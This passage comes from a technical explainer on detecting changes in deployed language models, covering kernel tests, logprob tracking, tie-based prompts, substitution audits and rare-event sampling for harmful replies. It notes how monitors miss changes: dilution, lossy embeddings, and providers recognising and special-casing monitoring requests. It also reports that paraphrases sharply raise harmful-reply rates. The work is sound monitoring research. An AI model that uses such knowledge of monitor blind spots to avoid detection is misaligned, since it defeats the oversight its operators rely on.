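When the change flipped between 5% and 10% of all labels, MMD with random Fourier features raised an alarm for 80.4% of the changed batches and 3.2% of the unchanged ones. The 3.2% may be too low because some of those unchanged batches had also been used to set the threshold. When the change flipped less than 0.6% of labels, the test detected almost nothing. Separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests raised an alarm for every batch, changed or not, because columns resembling ID numbers differed between the batches and the reference even without the change.

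Dilution may explain part of the failure on weak changes. At full strength, the weak change raised the share of positive labels by about 0.6 percentage points. If the rows had been random samples, that increase would have been about four standard errors in a test on the label column alone.

### When only a few outputs change

Drift may also replace only a small share s of the outputs, in which case MMD² is s² times what it would be if all of them changed. If 1% of outputs change, MMD² is therefore one ten-thousandth as large, and detecting the change with the same kernel takes roughly 10,000 times as many samples.

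The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test follows a similar rule. In the image experiments by Pullu and colleagues, the median p-value of the separate tests fell below 5% with 50 images when noise affected all of them. The rule predicts 200 images when noise affects half of them and 5,000 when it affects a tenth. The experiment found 200 and 10,000, but it didn't try any sizes between 1,000 and 10,000.

MMD and classifier accuracy depend on differences in probability, so they respond weakly to rare outputs even when the probability ratio is huge. If a dangerous answer goes from one in a million replies to one in a thousand, the total variation is about 0.001, and MMD² with a Gaussian kernel can't exceed 0.000002. The best possible classifier is right only 50.05% of the time, and it would take about 6 million held-out replies to show with 80% power that this is better than chance. As shown earlier, 3,000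 replies are usually enough for an operator who knows which answer to look for.

*Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for detecting small groups of unusual outputs whose form isn't known in advance. The test places a few Gaussian bumps in the embedding space and moves them towards regions where the deployed and reference samples differ most. Together, the bumps approximate the log ratio of the two distributions.

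Using only a few bumps limits how well the model can fit chance differences. The method sets its threshold by repeating the entire training on samples drawn from the reference, which accounts for any remaining overfitting but takes more computation. It found significant anomalies in embeddings with thousands of dimensions, but it works only if the unusual outputs form a detectable excess somewhere in the embedding.

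### What an embedding can hide

An embedding may discard the information needed to detect a shift. Suppose it represents the topic of a medical reply but not the numbers in it. If a model starts recommending 50 mg of a drug instead of 5 mg, the embeddings of its replies may have the same distribution as before. In that case, no test on those embeddings can detect the change, however many replies the operator collects.

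With a characteristic kernel, MMD is zero only if the distributions of the embeddings match, but the distributions of the original outputs can still differ because different outputs can have the same embedding. By the data processing inequality, the divergence between the embeddings is at most the divergence between the outputs, so a small value doesn't show that the outputs are similar. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that compression can hide a shift completely, though they expect this to be very rare unless someone causes it deliberately.

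Even when an embedding keeps some information about a shift, the choice of embedding can decide whether a test works. *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* (2026) compared three networks with the same architecture on a task built from retinal scans. With 1,500 observations, a network trained for test power detected the change in 37% of cases. An autoencoder trained to reproduce pixels detected it in 5.2%, and a network with random weights in 5.7%, both close to the false-alarm rate of 5%. On a task with images of digits, the network trained for test power detected the change in 38% of cases, and the other two each detected it in 20%.

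These results don't show whether the weaker embeddings had lost the difference or only diluted it among other features. More data would help if the difference was diluted. If it was lost, detecting it would require another embedding or a direct test of the outputs, such as comparing the doses in the medical replies.

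## How can a change in a deployed language model be detected?

On August 5, 2025, a routing error began sending some requests for Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes this bug and two others from the same weeks. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so the reply to a question in English might contain a Thai word. The other could drop the most likely token from consideration.

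Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline. They were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged reply could still end in a correct answer. Users complained, but at first the complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback.

Training can also change how often a model uses a rare word. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later traced this to a reward for playful metaphors, which it had used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere. A monitor that sampled only the other personalities would have measured about a third of the overall rate.

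Sometimes the model stays the same and the software around it changes. In March and April 2026, three changes made Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, perform worse, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. One of them lowered the default amount of reasoning. The API, through which other companies' software reaches the models, was unaffected, so a monitor that used the API would not have detected the changes. A monitor inside the product can also miss such a change. LiveNerf, a public tracker described in techtrenches.dev's *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, sends Claude Opus 5.5 the same 78 questions every day through Claude Code. It fixes the reasoning level, so it can't detect a new default.

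### Comparing every next-token probability

An operator who can run both versions of a model can give them the same text and directly compute any divergence between their next-token distributions.

Suppose that, between two versions of a model, the probability of a dangerous token after a certain prompt rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. Someone who samples replies to that prompt would rarely see the token. If the full next-token probabilities are available, running each version once on the prompt is enough to detect the change, and the token can be identified because it has the largest ratio of new to old probability.

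High-order divergences are more useful when computed directly from the model's probabilities than from samples, because sampling error doesn't inflate them, but they are still subject to numerical error. Anthropic's models compute next-token probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit number format. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bf16 values are 0.125 apart, so rounding a logit (the score that the model converts into a token's probability) in that range can change the token's probability by about 6%. If two copies of the same model round every logit differently, the KL divergence between them can reach roughly 0.001 nats.

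A dangerous token that goes from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ adds only 0.000014 nats to the KL divergence, which is far below this noise. But its probability ratio of 10 is much too large to be a rounding error of this kind. An operator who checks ratios should ignore tokens that remain below some minimum probability in both versions. Otherwise, a token that goes from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² will trigger an alarm, even though no user is likely ever to see it.

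The divergence also depends on whether the operator reads the probabilities before or after sampling removes unlikely tokens. Claude uses top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens up to a combined probability such as 0.99 or 0.999 and never draws the others. A token just outside this limit has probability zero after the cut. If a tiny change in the model moves it inside the limit, every divergence D_α(P‖Q) of order 1 or above becomes infinite.

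Comparing the probabilities before the cut avoids this problem, but it would have missed the bug that dropped the most likely token, because the error occurred during token selection. The bug is obvious after that step. If the dropped token had a probability of 0.9 and the other probabilities grow in proportion, the divergence is −ln 0.1, or 2.3 nats, at every order. The operator therefore needs to check both stages under realistic conditions. Anthropic found that this bug appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), and that even switching on debugging tools could affect it.

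The comparison is exact only for the text the operator tries. In the earlier "Override" example, the two models behave identically unless a reply begins with that word, so a comparison after any other first word gives zero. Running logged conversations through both versions covers the common cases but may miss a rare trigger.

### Identical requests, different numbers

An unchanged model can return different logprobs for the same prompt, as GPT-4.1 did for the letter "x". Chauvin and colleagues explain that the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic, and that successive requests may go to different hardware. A monitor that reported every difference would raise false alarms almost constantly.

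Repeating the request when collecting both the reference samples and the new samples shows how much the numbers normally vary, and a permutation test can allow for that variation if it is the same in both sets. Suppose a provider uses one type of chip at night and adds another during the day. If the reference samples all come from the night and the new samples from the day, a sensitive test will report a change even though the model's weights are the same.

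Whether this counts as a false alarm depends on the purpose of the test. Chauvin and colleagues want to detect any systematic difference, since it can make research harder to reproduce. An operator who wants to detect only changes to the weights should collect reference samples at different hours over many days, and keep each day's samples together when shuffling them in the permutation test.

### Logprob tracking

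Customers who can get only the most likely tokens' logprobs can use logprob tracking, the method Chauvin and colleagues propose. It works as follows:

1. Send the prompt "x" several times on each side, and request one token of output each time.
2. For every token in any of the returned lists, average its logprob over the samples on each side. If a list lacks the token, use the lowest logprob in that list.
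3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens.
4. Shuffle the samples between the two sides many times to find how large this result can be by chance.

The statistic in step 3 is

S = (1/n) Σ |average logprob of token t now − average logprob of token t in the reference|

where n is the number of tokens. This is the average size of the log ratio. Unlike KL divergence, it gives every listed token the same weight and doesn't let positive and negative log ratios cancel.

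Suppose the provider returns probabilities for 20 tokens. In one case, the probability of the most likely token rises from 50% to 51% and the others shrink in proportion. In another, the probability of the least likely token on the list doubles from 0.01% to 0.02%.

| Change | KL divergence (nats) | S |
|---|---|---|
| Common token, 50% to 51% | 0.00020 | 0.020 |
| Rare token, 0.01% to 0.02% | 0.00004 | 0.035 |

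KL divergence is about five times as large for the common token's change as for the rare token's, but S is larger for the rare token's change. Logprob tracking is therefore quite sensitive to changes in uncommon tokens if they are on the list.

Most rare tokens aren't on the list of logprobs that the API returns. If the lowest listed probability is 0.01%, a token can go from one in a million to one in 20,000 without appearing. If it rises to one in a thousand, it joins the list, and the method compares its new probability with the lowest one in the old list. This gives a log ratio of 2.3 instead of the true 6.9, but still adds about 0.11 to S. With a list of only five tokens, the lowest probability may well be above one in a thousand, and the token still wouldn't appear. Fireworks AI and Azure returned only five logprobs in the study, and xAI returned eight.

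### The TinyChange benchmark

To compare detection methods, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a collection of 290 altered models. It contains 58 versions of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They made each version by training the original model further on 1 to 512 ordinary conversations, removing some of its weights, or adding random noise to its weights.

They compared logprob tracking with Gao and colleagues' Model Equality Testing and with a test that compares accuracy on each of 100 multiple-choice abstract algebra questions. Each comparison used ten samples per prompt on each side. The AUC is the probability that a method's statistic is larger for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

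| | Logprob tracking | Algebra questions | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUC | 0.915 | 0.878 | 0.670 |
| Smallest share of removed weights with an AUC of at least 0.9 | 1 in 1,024 or less | 1 in 16 | 1 in 2 |
| Cost of hourly tests for a year at GPT-4.1's prices | $0.14 | $332 | $146 |

The uncertainty ranges for the first two AUCs overlap considerably (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944), so the average alone is weak evidence that logprob tracking is more accurate than the algebra test. Logprob tracking is far cheaper, however, and its accuracy advantage is clearer for small changes. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation.

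All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

An AUC doesn't give a test's power at any particular false-alarm rate, and frequent monitoring needs that rate to be very low. Hourly tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 440 false alarms a year for each endpoint (one model as served by one provider). Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a much stricter rule when they monitored 189 real endpoints from 10 providers for over four months. They compared each run of 24 hourly samples with the next, and reported a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

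An S of 1 means the listed tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of 2.7. The live monitoring was therefore far less sensitive than the benchmark results suggest, and many small changes may have gone unreported.

Chauvin's team found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, 34 of them in models with openly published weights. The team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two declined to give details, although one of these said it makes changes regularly. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of an update to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change large enough to report.

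### Comparing the text token by token

Model Equality Testing needs only text. It applies maximum mean discrepancy, the kernel measure described earlier, to replies to the same prompts. As Chauvin and colleagues describe it, the kernel is based on Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two replies have different tokens. If similarity is the number of positions where the tokens match, then for a given prompt

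MMD² = Σ over positions Σ over tokens (deployed frequency − reference frequency)²

The test therefore measures squared differences in how often each token appears at each position. Unlike chi-square divergence, it doesn't divide by the reference probability, so changes in rare tokens add very little to the sum. A token that goes from one in a million to one in a thousand adds about 0.000001, while one that goes from 50% to 52% adds 0.0004, about 400 times as much.

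The sum also ignores correlations between tokens at different positions. Suppose a model outputs "yes safe" for half of all requests and "no unsafe" for the other half. If it changes to "yes unsafe" for half and "no safe" for the other half, every token is as frequent at its position as before, so MMD² is zero.

The test is also weak when only some requests go to a different model. The number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the square of the share of requests affected, as described in the previous section. Detecting a fault that affects 16% of requests therefore takes about 39 times as many samples as detecting one that affects all of them. At 0.8%, the share at the start of Anthropic's routing error, it takes about 16,000 times as many.

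Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare the meanings of replies instead of their tokens. They embed the replies and compute two sets of similarity scores, one for pairs of reference replies and one for pairs made up of a reference reply and a test reply. Their test statistic is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets. To get a p-value, they shuffle the replies and recompute the scores. They shuffle replies rather than scores because scores that share a reply aren't independent.

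Harmless rewording does not trigger this test, though it would trigger a comparison of tokens. It, too, is weak at detecting rare outputs. With 100 replies on each side, one dangerous reply affects only 1% of the scores between the two sides. Even if those scores are unlike all the others, they add only about 0.0035 nats to a divergence that can reach 0.693 nats. Rauba and colleagues also point out that the test detects only differences that appear in the similarity scores.

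### Prompts on which two tokens tie

An operator needs fewer samples if they choose prompts whose answers are unusually sensitive to changes in the model. The B3IT method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) looks for "border inputs", which are prompts on which two tokens tie for most likely.

The method relies on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The software divides every logit by the temperature T before converting the logits into probabilities, so a low temperature widens the gaps between logits. Suppose two tokens have equal logits, no other token is competitive, and a small change in the model raises one of the two logits by 0.01. The table shows how often the model then chooses the token with the higher logit.

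| Temperature | Before the change | After the change | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.25% | 0.00001 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 73% | 0.11 |
| 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% | 0.69 |

At a temperature of 1, the change is almost impossible to notice. At 0.001, a few samples reveal it.

Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For a very small change in the weights, the performance of the best possible test depends on a signal-to-noise ratio. The square of this ratio is the variance of the resulting logit changes under the model's token probabilities, divided by T², where T is the temperature. The squared ratio is about twice the KL divergence per sample. If two tokens tie for the highest logit, the variance stays above zero as the temperature falls, so the ratio grows without limit for almost any direction in which the weights change. If one token is ahead, the model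 chooses it almost every time, so the variance shrinks much faster than 1/T² grows and the ratio falls to zero. An ordinary prompt at temperature zero is therefore a very poor detector of small changes.

Exact ties should almost never happen with exact arithmetic, but rounding makes them common. In bf16, for instance, any two logits that round to the same multiple of 0.125 become equal. Nondeterminism makes it possible to find ties from the text alone, because without it a model at temperature zero would normally give the same answer every time. B3IT uses this variation to find its prompts. It sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer.

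Chauvin and colleagues then collect 50 reference answers to each of five such prompts. For each later check, they collect only three answers per prompt and average the total variation between the old and new answers over the five prompts. If two tokens were tied and the model now always returns one of them, the true total variation is 0.5.

Three answers per prompt give only a very rough estimate, however. If two answers are equally likely and the model has not changed, the estimated total variation for one prompt is about 0.25 on average. It rises to 0.5 when all three answers are identical, which happens by chance a quarter of the time. All five prompts reach 0.5 in the same check about 0.1% of the time. With hourly checks, that would happen about nine times a year, so the operator should wait for the result to persist.

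On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method, a version of Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, reached 0.61 at a similar cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues looked for ties on 131 commercial endpoints, which served 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one on 78% of the endpoints. For some reasoning models, this required paying for extra reasoning tokens with each request. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and reported a change only if the average total variation stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. They reported changes on eight endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider had redirected traffic from an older Mistral model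 to an entirely different one. The evidence for the other seven is mostly the statistical pattern.

A model with different ties needs different prompts, so the operator has to repeat the search for each model and after each confirmed change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by sending one fixed set of ordinary prompts to every endpoint. It accumulates evidence over time with e-values, which correspond to the bettor's wealth in testing by betting.

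B3IT can't directly detect a change in the probability of a rare token. If a dangerous token's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand at normal temperature, the token is still practically impossible at temperature zero. But if retraining caused the rise, it may also break a tie between the most likely tokens on an unrelated prompt. B3IT would then detect that the model had changed, but would provide no evidence about the dangerous token.

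### Scoring the text with a local copy

A customer with a local copy of an openly published model can calculate how likely that model was to write each reply from a provider. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses this to find providers that answer some requests with a cheaper model.

Honest providers may choose different temperatures, add their own instructions to the prompt, or penalize repetition. Any of these choices can cause a false alarm if the customer compares an endpoint with a single reference configuration. Mei and colleagues therefore use 16 to 19 acceptable configurations in each experiment, each with its own reference distribution.

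Their test starts with surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability. It then takes these steps:

1. At each position in a reply, subtract the average surprisal the local model would expect from the surprisal of the actual token.
2. Add up the differences over the reply, and divide the total by its expected standard deviation. The result is the reply's score, z.
3. Choose one temperature for the local model that brings the sum of all the replies' scores as close to zero as possible.
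4. Count the replies whose score at that temperature is above 3.
5. Raise an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold that every acceptable configuration would stay within at least 95% of the time.

Step 3 removes shifts that affect the whole batch, such as those caused by an unusual temperature setting. Replies from a substitute model tend to contain a few tokens to which the claimed model assigns very low probability, so these replies stand out at any temperature.

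The total in step 2 is related to KL divergence but isn't a divergence. Before any adjustment of the temperature, its average at a given position is

KL(P‖Q) + entropy of P − entropy of Q

where entropy is the average surprisal of a distribution's own tokens. If the deployed model is more predictable than the reference, the entropy terms can make the result zero or negative even though the two models differ. The test counts only high scores, so it misses such a change.

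Mei and colleagues tested the method on 26 honest endpoints that served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. They also simulated providers that secretly answered 10% of requests with another model. The table gives results for 200 requests with the main substitute, an earlier release for Qwen and a smaller model from the same family for Gemma.

| Claimed model and maximum reply length | Power | Highest false-alarm rate at an honest endpoint |
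|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 30 tokens | 33% | 3.5% |
| Qwen, 400 tokens | 69% | 0.2% |
| Gemma, 30 tokens | 89% | 0.3% |
| Gemma, 400 tokens | 100% | 6.9% |

Across all the substitutes, the test's power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 cases. The test did worst on the same earlier Qwen release on its developer's platform. With long replies, it almost never detected this release, even when the release answered a quarter of the requests.

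An adapted version of Model Equality Testing had no power on short replies when its threshold allowed for the same configurations. One likely reason is the rule about squared shares, which makes a 10% substitution very hard to detect. This result doesn't show that the original test fails in general, because that test was built to compare an endpoint with a much narrower reference. Here the threshold had to allow for penalties and temperature changes that the statistic can't distinguish from a new model.

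API-TAIL's results also depend on the range of configurations considered acceptable. When Mei and colleagues left out the penalty settings, the false-alarm rate at the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose from 3.5% to 26.9%. An endpoint that added its own instructions to the prompt failed 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. Because its provider had disclosed the practice, the customer has to decide whether such an alarm is false.

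In the experiments, the test's power on long Qwen replies fell from 69% to 8% when it used logprobs for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position instead of the whole vocabulary. The tokens that distinguish a substitute model from the original are often outside the top 20.

API-TAIL is sensitive to unlikely tokens, but it raises an alarm only when many replies are affected. In the short Qwen experiment, the alarm required at least eight atypical replies out of 200. If a model's only change is a dangerous answer in one reply per thousand, 82% of 200-reply batches contain no such answer, and the others rarely contain more than one. A single unlikely token also adds less to the score of a long reply. If the surprisal has a variance of 1 at each position, a one-in-a-million token adds about 2.5 to the score of a 30-token reply but only 0.7 to that of a 400-token reply.

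### Changes confined to rare prompts

A change may affect only a small share of prompts. If one prompt in a thousand triggers it, a random sample of 25 prompts has about a 2.5% chance of including one that does. Collecting more replies to the same 25 prompts doesn't raise that chance.

Logprob tracking and B3IT can sometimes avoid this limit, because retraining a model for one purpose usually changes weights throughout the model. Chauvin and colleagues expect most realistic changes to affect the first token after almost any prompt, and their results with single steps of fine-tuning support this. But they fine-tuned on ordinary conversations, so the benchmark doesn't test changes designed to affect only certain prompts.

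If the weights stay the same, the side effect disappears. A provider might send only long or difficult requests to a cheaper model, and a test prompt such as the letter "x" would never reach it. One of the Claude Code bugs from 2026 affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A monitor that opens a new session for each prompt can't detect this bug, however sensitive its statistic. Anthropic reports that the change that caused the bug passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use, and that confirming the cause took over a week.

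A provider could also recognise monitoring requests and answer them with the original model. One-token requests for "x" are easy to spot, and a provider can refuse them. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter began to require at least 16 tokens of output, although OpenAI's own API did not.

Tests on real traffic avoid most of these problems. API-TAIL can score replies to ordinary requests, so a provider can't easily tell which requests the customer will check. An operator with full access can run a random sample of live conversations through the reference model, including long ones and ones that resume after a pause. Rare prompts are still rare in real traffic, so a small sample will usually miss them.

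## How is the probability of a rare output measured directly?

An operator who knows which output to worry about can define it as an event, such as "the reply contains the dangerous answer", and estimate its probability under both the reference model and the deployed model, without comparing whole distributions. Even tiny probabilities matter for a large service. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, an answer given in one reply per million would appear about 2,500 times a day.

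### Plain sampling

The simplest method is to collect n replies and count the dangerous ones. If each reply independently has probability p of being dangerous, the chance that none of the n replies is dangerous is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if no dangerous reply appears, the operator can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. For example, 1,000 safe replies are still compatible with a rate of 3 in 1,000, and showing that the rate is below one in a million requires about 3 million safe replies.

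Measuring a rate takes even more replies. If an output has probability p, the relative standard error of its measured rate over n replies is about 1/√(np), so an error of 10% requires about 100 occurrences. For a one-in-a-million output, that means about 100 million replies.

It is easier to show that a rate has risen than to measure how much it has risen. In the earlier example, five refund promises from the deployed model and none from the reference model were enough for an alarm. If the rate of a dangerous answer rises from one in a million to one in a thousand and the operator collects 9,000 replies from each model, the deployed model gives at least five dangerous answers about 95% of the time. The operator still couldn't distinguish a tenfold rise from a thousandfold one, because 9,000 reference replies with no dangerous answers show only that the reference rate is below about 1 in 3,000.

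Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, collected 4.2 million completions of a single prompt from a small model that writes children's stories. They were interested in extreme completions, such as stories far too hard for children to read. Plain sampling produced many more ordinary stories than they needed, and few or none of the most extreme ones.

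### Importance sampling

Importance sampling, mentioned earlier as a use of probability ratios, draws replies from a second distribution that produces the event more often. This distribution, G, is called the proposal. Let h(x) be 1 if reply x is dangerous and 0 otherwise. The probability of the event E under the model P is then

P(E) = average of h(x) · P(x)/G(x) over replies from G

The ratio corrects for the proposal's bias. If the proposal makes a dangerous answer 100,000 times more likely, each occurrence counts for only 1/100,000. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every dangerous answer that the model can.

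Suppose only one answer is dangerous, and its probability is one in a million under the model and 10% under the proposal. A sample of 1,000 replies from the proposal contains that answer about 100 times, and the estimate has a relative standard error of 9.5%. Plain sampling would need about 111 million replies to be as precise.

A drift check can use the same replies for both models. The operator weights each dangerous reply once by its probability under the deployed model and once by its probability under the reference model, then compares the two averages. This requires the probability of each full reply under both models and the proposal, so the text alone isn't enough.

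The number of replies needed depends on the order-2 Rényi divergence. Let T be the distribution of the model's dangerous replies alone, so that T(x) = P(x)/P(E) for a dangerous reply and 0 for any other. T is the target, and the weight of a reply is T(x)/G(x). The average weight under G is 1, and the average squared weight is

Σ G(x) · (T(x)/G(x))² = Σ T(x)²/G(x) = e^(D₂(T‖G))

The variance of the average weight over n replies is therefore (e^(D₂(T‖G)) − 1)/n. *Entropy minimizing distributions are worst-case optimal importance proposals* (Cérou, Héas and Rousset, 2022) gives this formula for any target and proposal. The square root of the variance is the relative standard error of the estimated probability. The table applies this to a one-in-a-million event, assuming the proposal produces the dangerous replies in the same proportions as the model does.

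| Share of dangerous replies under the proposal | D₂(T‖G) in nats | Replies needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million (plain sampling) | 13.8 | 100 million |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 100,000 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 900 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 100 |

*Importance Sampling* (2015) interprets the inverse of the average squared weight as the share of the sample that effectively counts. In the third row that share is 10%, so 1,000 replies count as about 100.

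A proposal can also produce dangerous replies in the wrong proportions. Suppose the dangerous answer has two wordings, and the model uses the first 90% of the time and the second 10%. The proposal gives the first wording in 10% of its replies and the second in one per million. The divergence of order 2 is then 9.2 nats, and reducing the error to 10% requires a million replies.

With only 1,000 replies, the second wording almost never appears, and the estimate is typically about 10% too low. In about one run in a thousand it appears, and the estimate is about 100 times too high. These rare runs account for nearly all of the variance. The KL divergence is 3.1 nats, so the e^KL rule from Chatterjee and Diaconis gives a sample size of roughly 23 replies, which is usually enough for a rough figure but far too few to get the error down to 10%.

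The mistake is more serious if the proposal misses the common wording. If the second wording made up 90% of the model's dangerous answers, the typical estimate would be ten times too low. *Beyond exponential tilting* explains that importance sampling with too few samples tends to underestimate the probability, because the replies that carry most of the weight haven't been sampled.

Dorman and colleagues build a proposal distribution without a second model. They multiply the probability of each story by a factor that depends on its score, so that stories with extreme scores become more likely. To sample from this distribution, they repeatedly cut a story at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a fixed rule. They combine samples drawn with several strengths of this bias. Successive stories share text, so they aren't independent. The researchers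 discard runs that haven't converged.

### Harmful replies in 10,000 attempts

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first measured how much one can miss by checking only a single reply. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the safety training. For each request, they generated one reply by choosing the most likely token at every step, then sampled 10,000 replies at random. A language model judged which replies were harmful.

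| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase could come from the judge. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to produce at least one harmful reply even if the model never gave any. Errors at this rate can also hide drift. If the true rate of harmful replies rose tenfold, from one in a million to one in 100,000, the measured rate would rise only from 101 to 110 per million.

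For importance sampling, they sampled replies from a proposal, a version of each model that was more prone to harmful replies. They tried a range of proposals on a tenth of the requests, chose one, and used it for all 313. The estimates agreed with those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

This comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates, because it left out requests for which plain sampling had found nothing. For one request to Phi-4, the method gave a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too small to check with any feasible number of plain samples.

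Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated probability of a harmful reply. The researchers had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request and estimated this probability for each one. For that same request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015 with the most harmful paraphrase. Plain sampling supports this finding. On a subset of 100 requests, the researchers sampled 100 replies to each request from Llama-3.1-8B, and 11% of the requests received at least one harmful reply. When they replaced each request with its highest-estimate paraphrase, the share rose to 61%. A low probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe for similar requests.

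### Reaching a rare event in steps

The methods described so far keep the prompt fixed and let the reply vary. An operator can also ask how often prompts drawn from a distribution lead to the event. For example, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies how often a particular token is the model's most likely next token, in cases where this happens with probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

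Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a rare event into a series of less rare ones. One of their events is a reply of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power. The procedure needs only the text of the replies:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts from a fixed distribution and record the length of each reply.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest replies. The shortest of those replies sets the first threshold.
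3. Make random changes to these prompts until there are 1,000 again, and reject any change that takes the reply below the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with higher thresholds until at least a tenth of the replies reach 20,000 tokens.

If E₁, E₂, …, E_m are the successive events, each contained in the one before, and E_m is the event of interest, then

P(E_m) = P(E₁) × P(E₂ given E₁) × … × P(E_m given E_(m−1))

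For the model OLMo-3-7B, the first two thresholds were 479 and 992 tokens, and 38.5% of the last set reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385, or 0.00385.

The saving in prompts grows as the event becomes rarer. Estimating a one-in-a-million probability takes six steps, each with a probability of one in ten, and about 5,500 prompts in total. If the samples were independent, the relative error would be 23%, and plain sampling would need about 18 million prompts to match that error. The real error is larger because the changed prompts resemble the ones they came from.

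Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models and two commercial ones. Using 3,700 prompts, they estimated a probability of 0.00034 that a reply from Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its high reasoning setting, would reach 20,000 tokens. Plain sampling with the same number of prompts would have found about one such reply. In four settings with more common events, the average estimate from five runs fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. The researchers claim accuracy only within the range those checks cover.

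The researchers' prompts are very different from ordinary traffic. They made each one by using a small language model's representation of its vocabulary to turn random numbers into a string of 40 tokens. When they used a different model for this step, the estimate for NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B fell from 54.5% to 0.93%. They therefore present the results as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as rates to expect in deployment.

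The method also needs a score that rises gradually towards the event. Length works well, but a reply either contains a forbidden name or doesn't, so the operator needs another measure of progress to set intermediate thresholds.

Liu and colleagues apply a similar idea, called Weighted Ensemble, while the model is still generating text. They start many replies to one prompt and give each an equal share of the total probability. At regular intervals, they group the unfinished replies by how likely each seems to lead to the event, copy some and drop others, and divide each group's probability equally among its members. If a promising group holds 0.1% of the probability and the method expands it to 100 replies, each carries 0.001%. The final estimate is the sum of the shares of the replies in which the event occurs. It is correct on average for any grouping, but a poor grouping makes it very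 noisy.

One test estimated the probability that a small model would continue a children's story with toxic text. Plain sampling produced 13 toxic continuations in about a million samples, a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The most efficient version of Weighted Ensemble, which used 14,336 continuations per run, gave an average estimate of 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 runs. This version was about twice as efficient as plain sampling, but the standard deviation of single runs was 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, so one run would give an unreliable estimate.

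Angell and colleagues' method did worse in the same test. Its standard deviation was 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, whereas plain sampling with the same number of replies would give 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. This result comes from a single prompt in a comparison by the developers of a competing method, but it shows that importance sampling doesn't always reduce the number of samples needed.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

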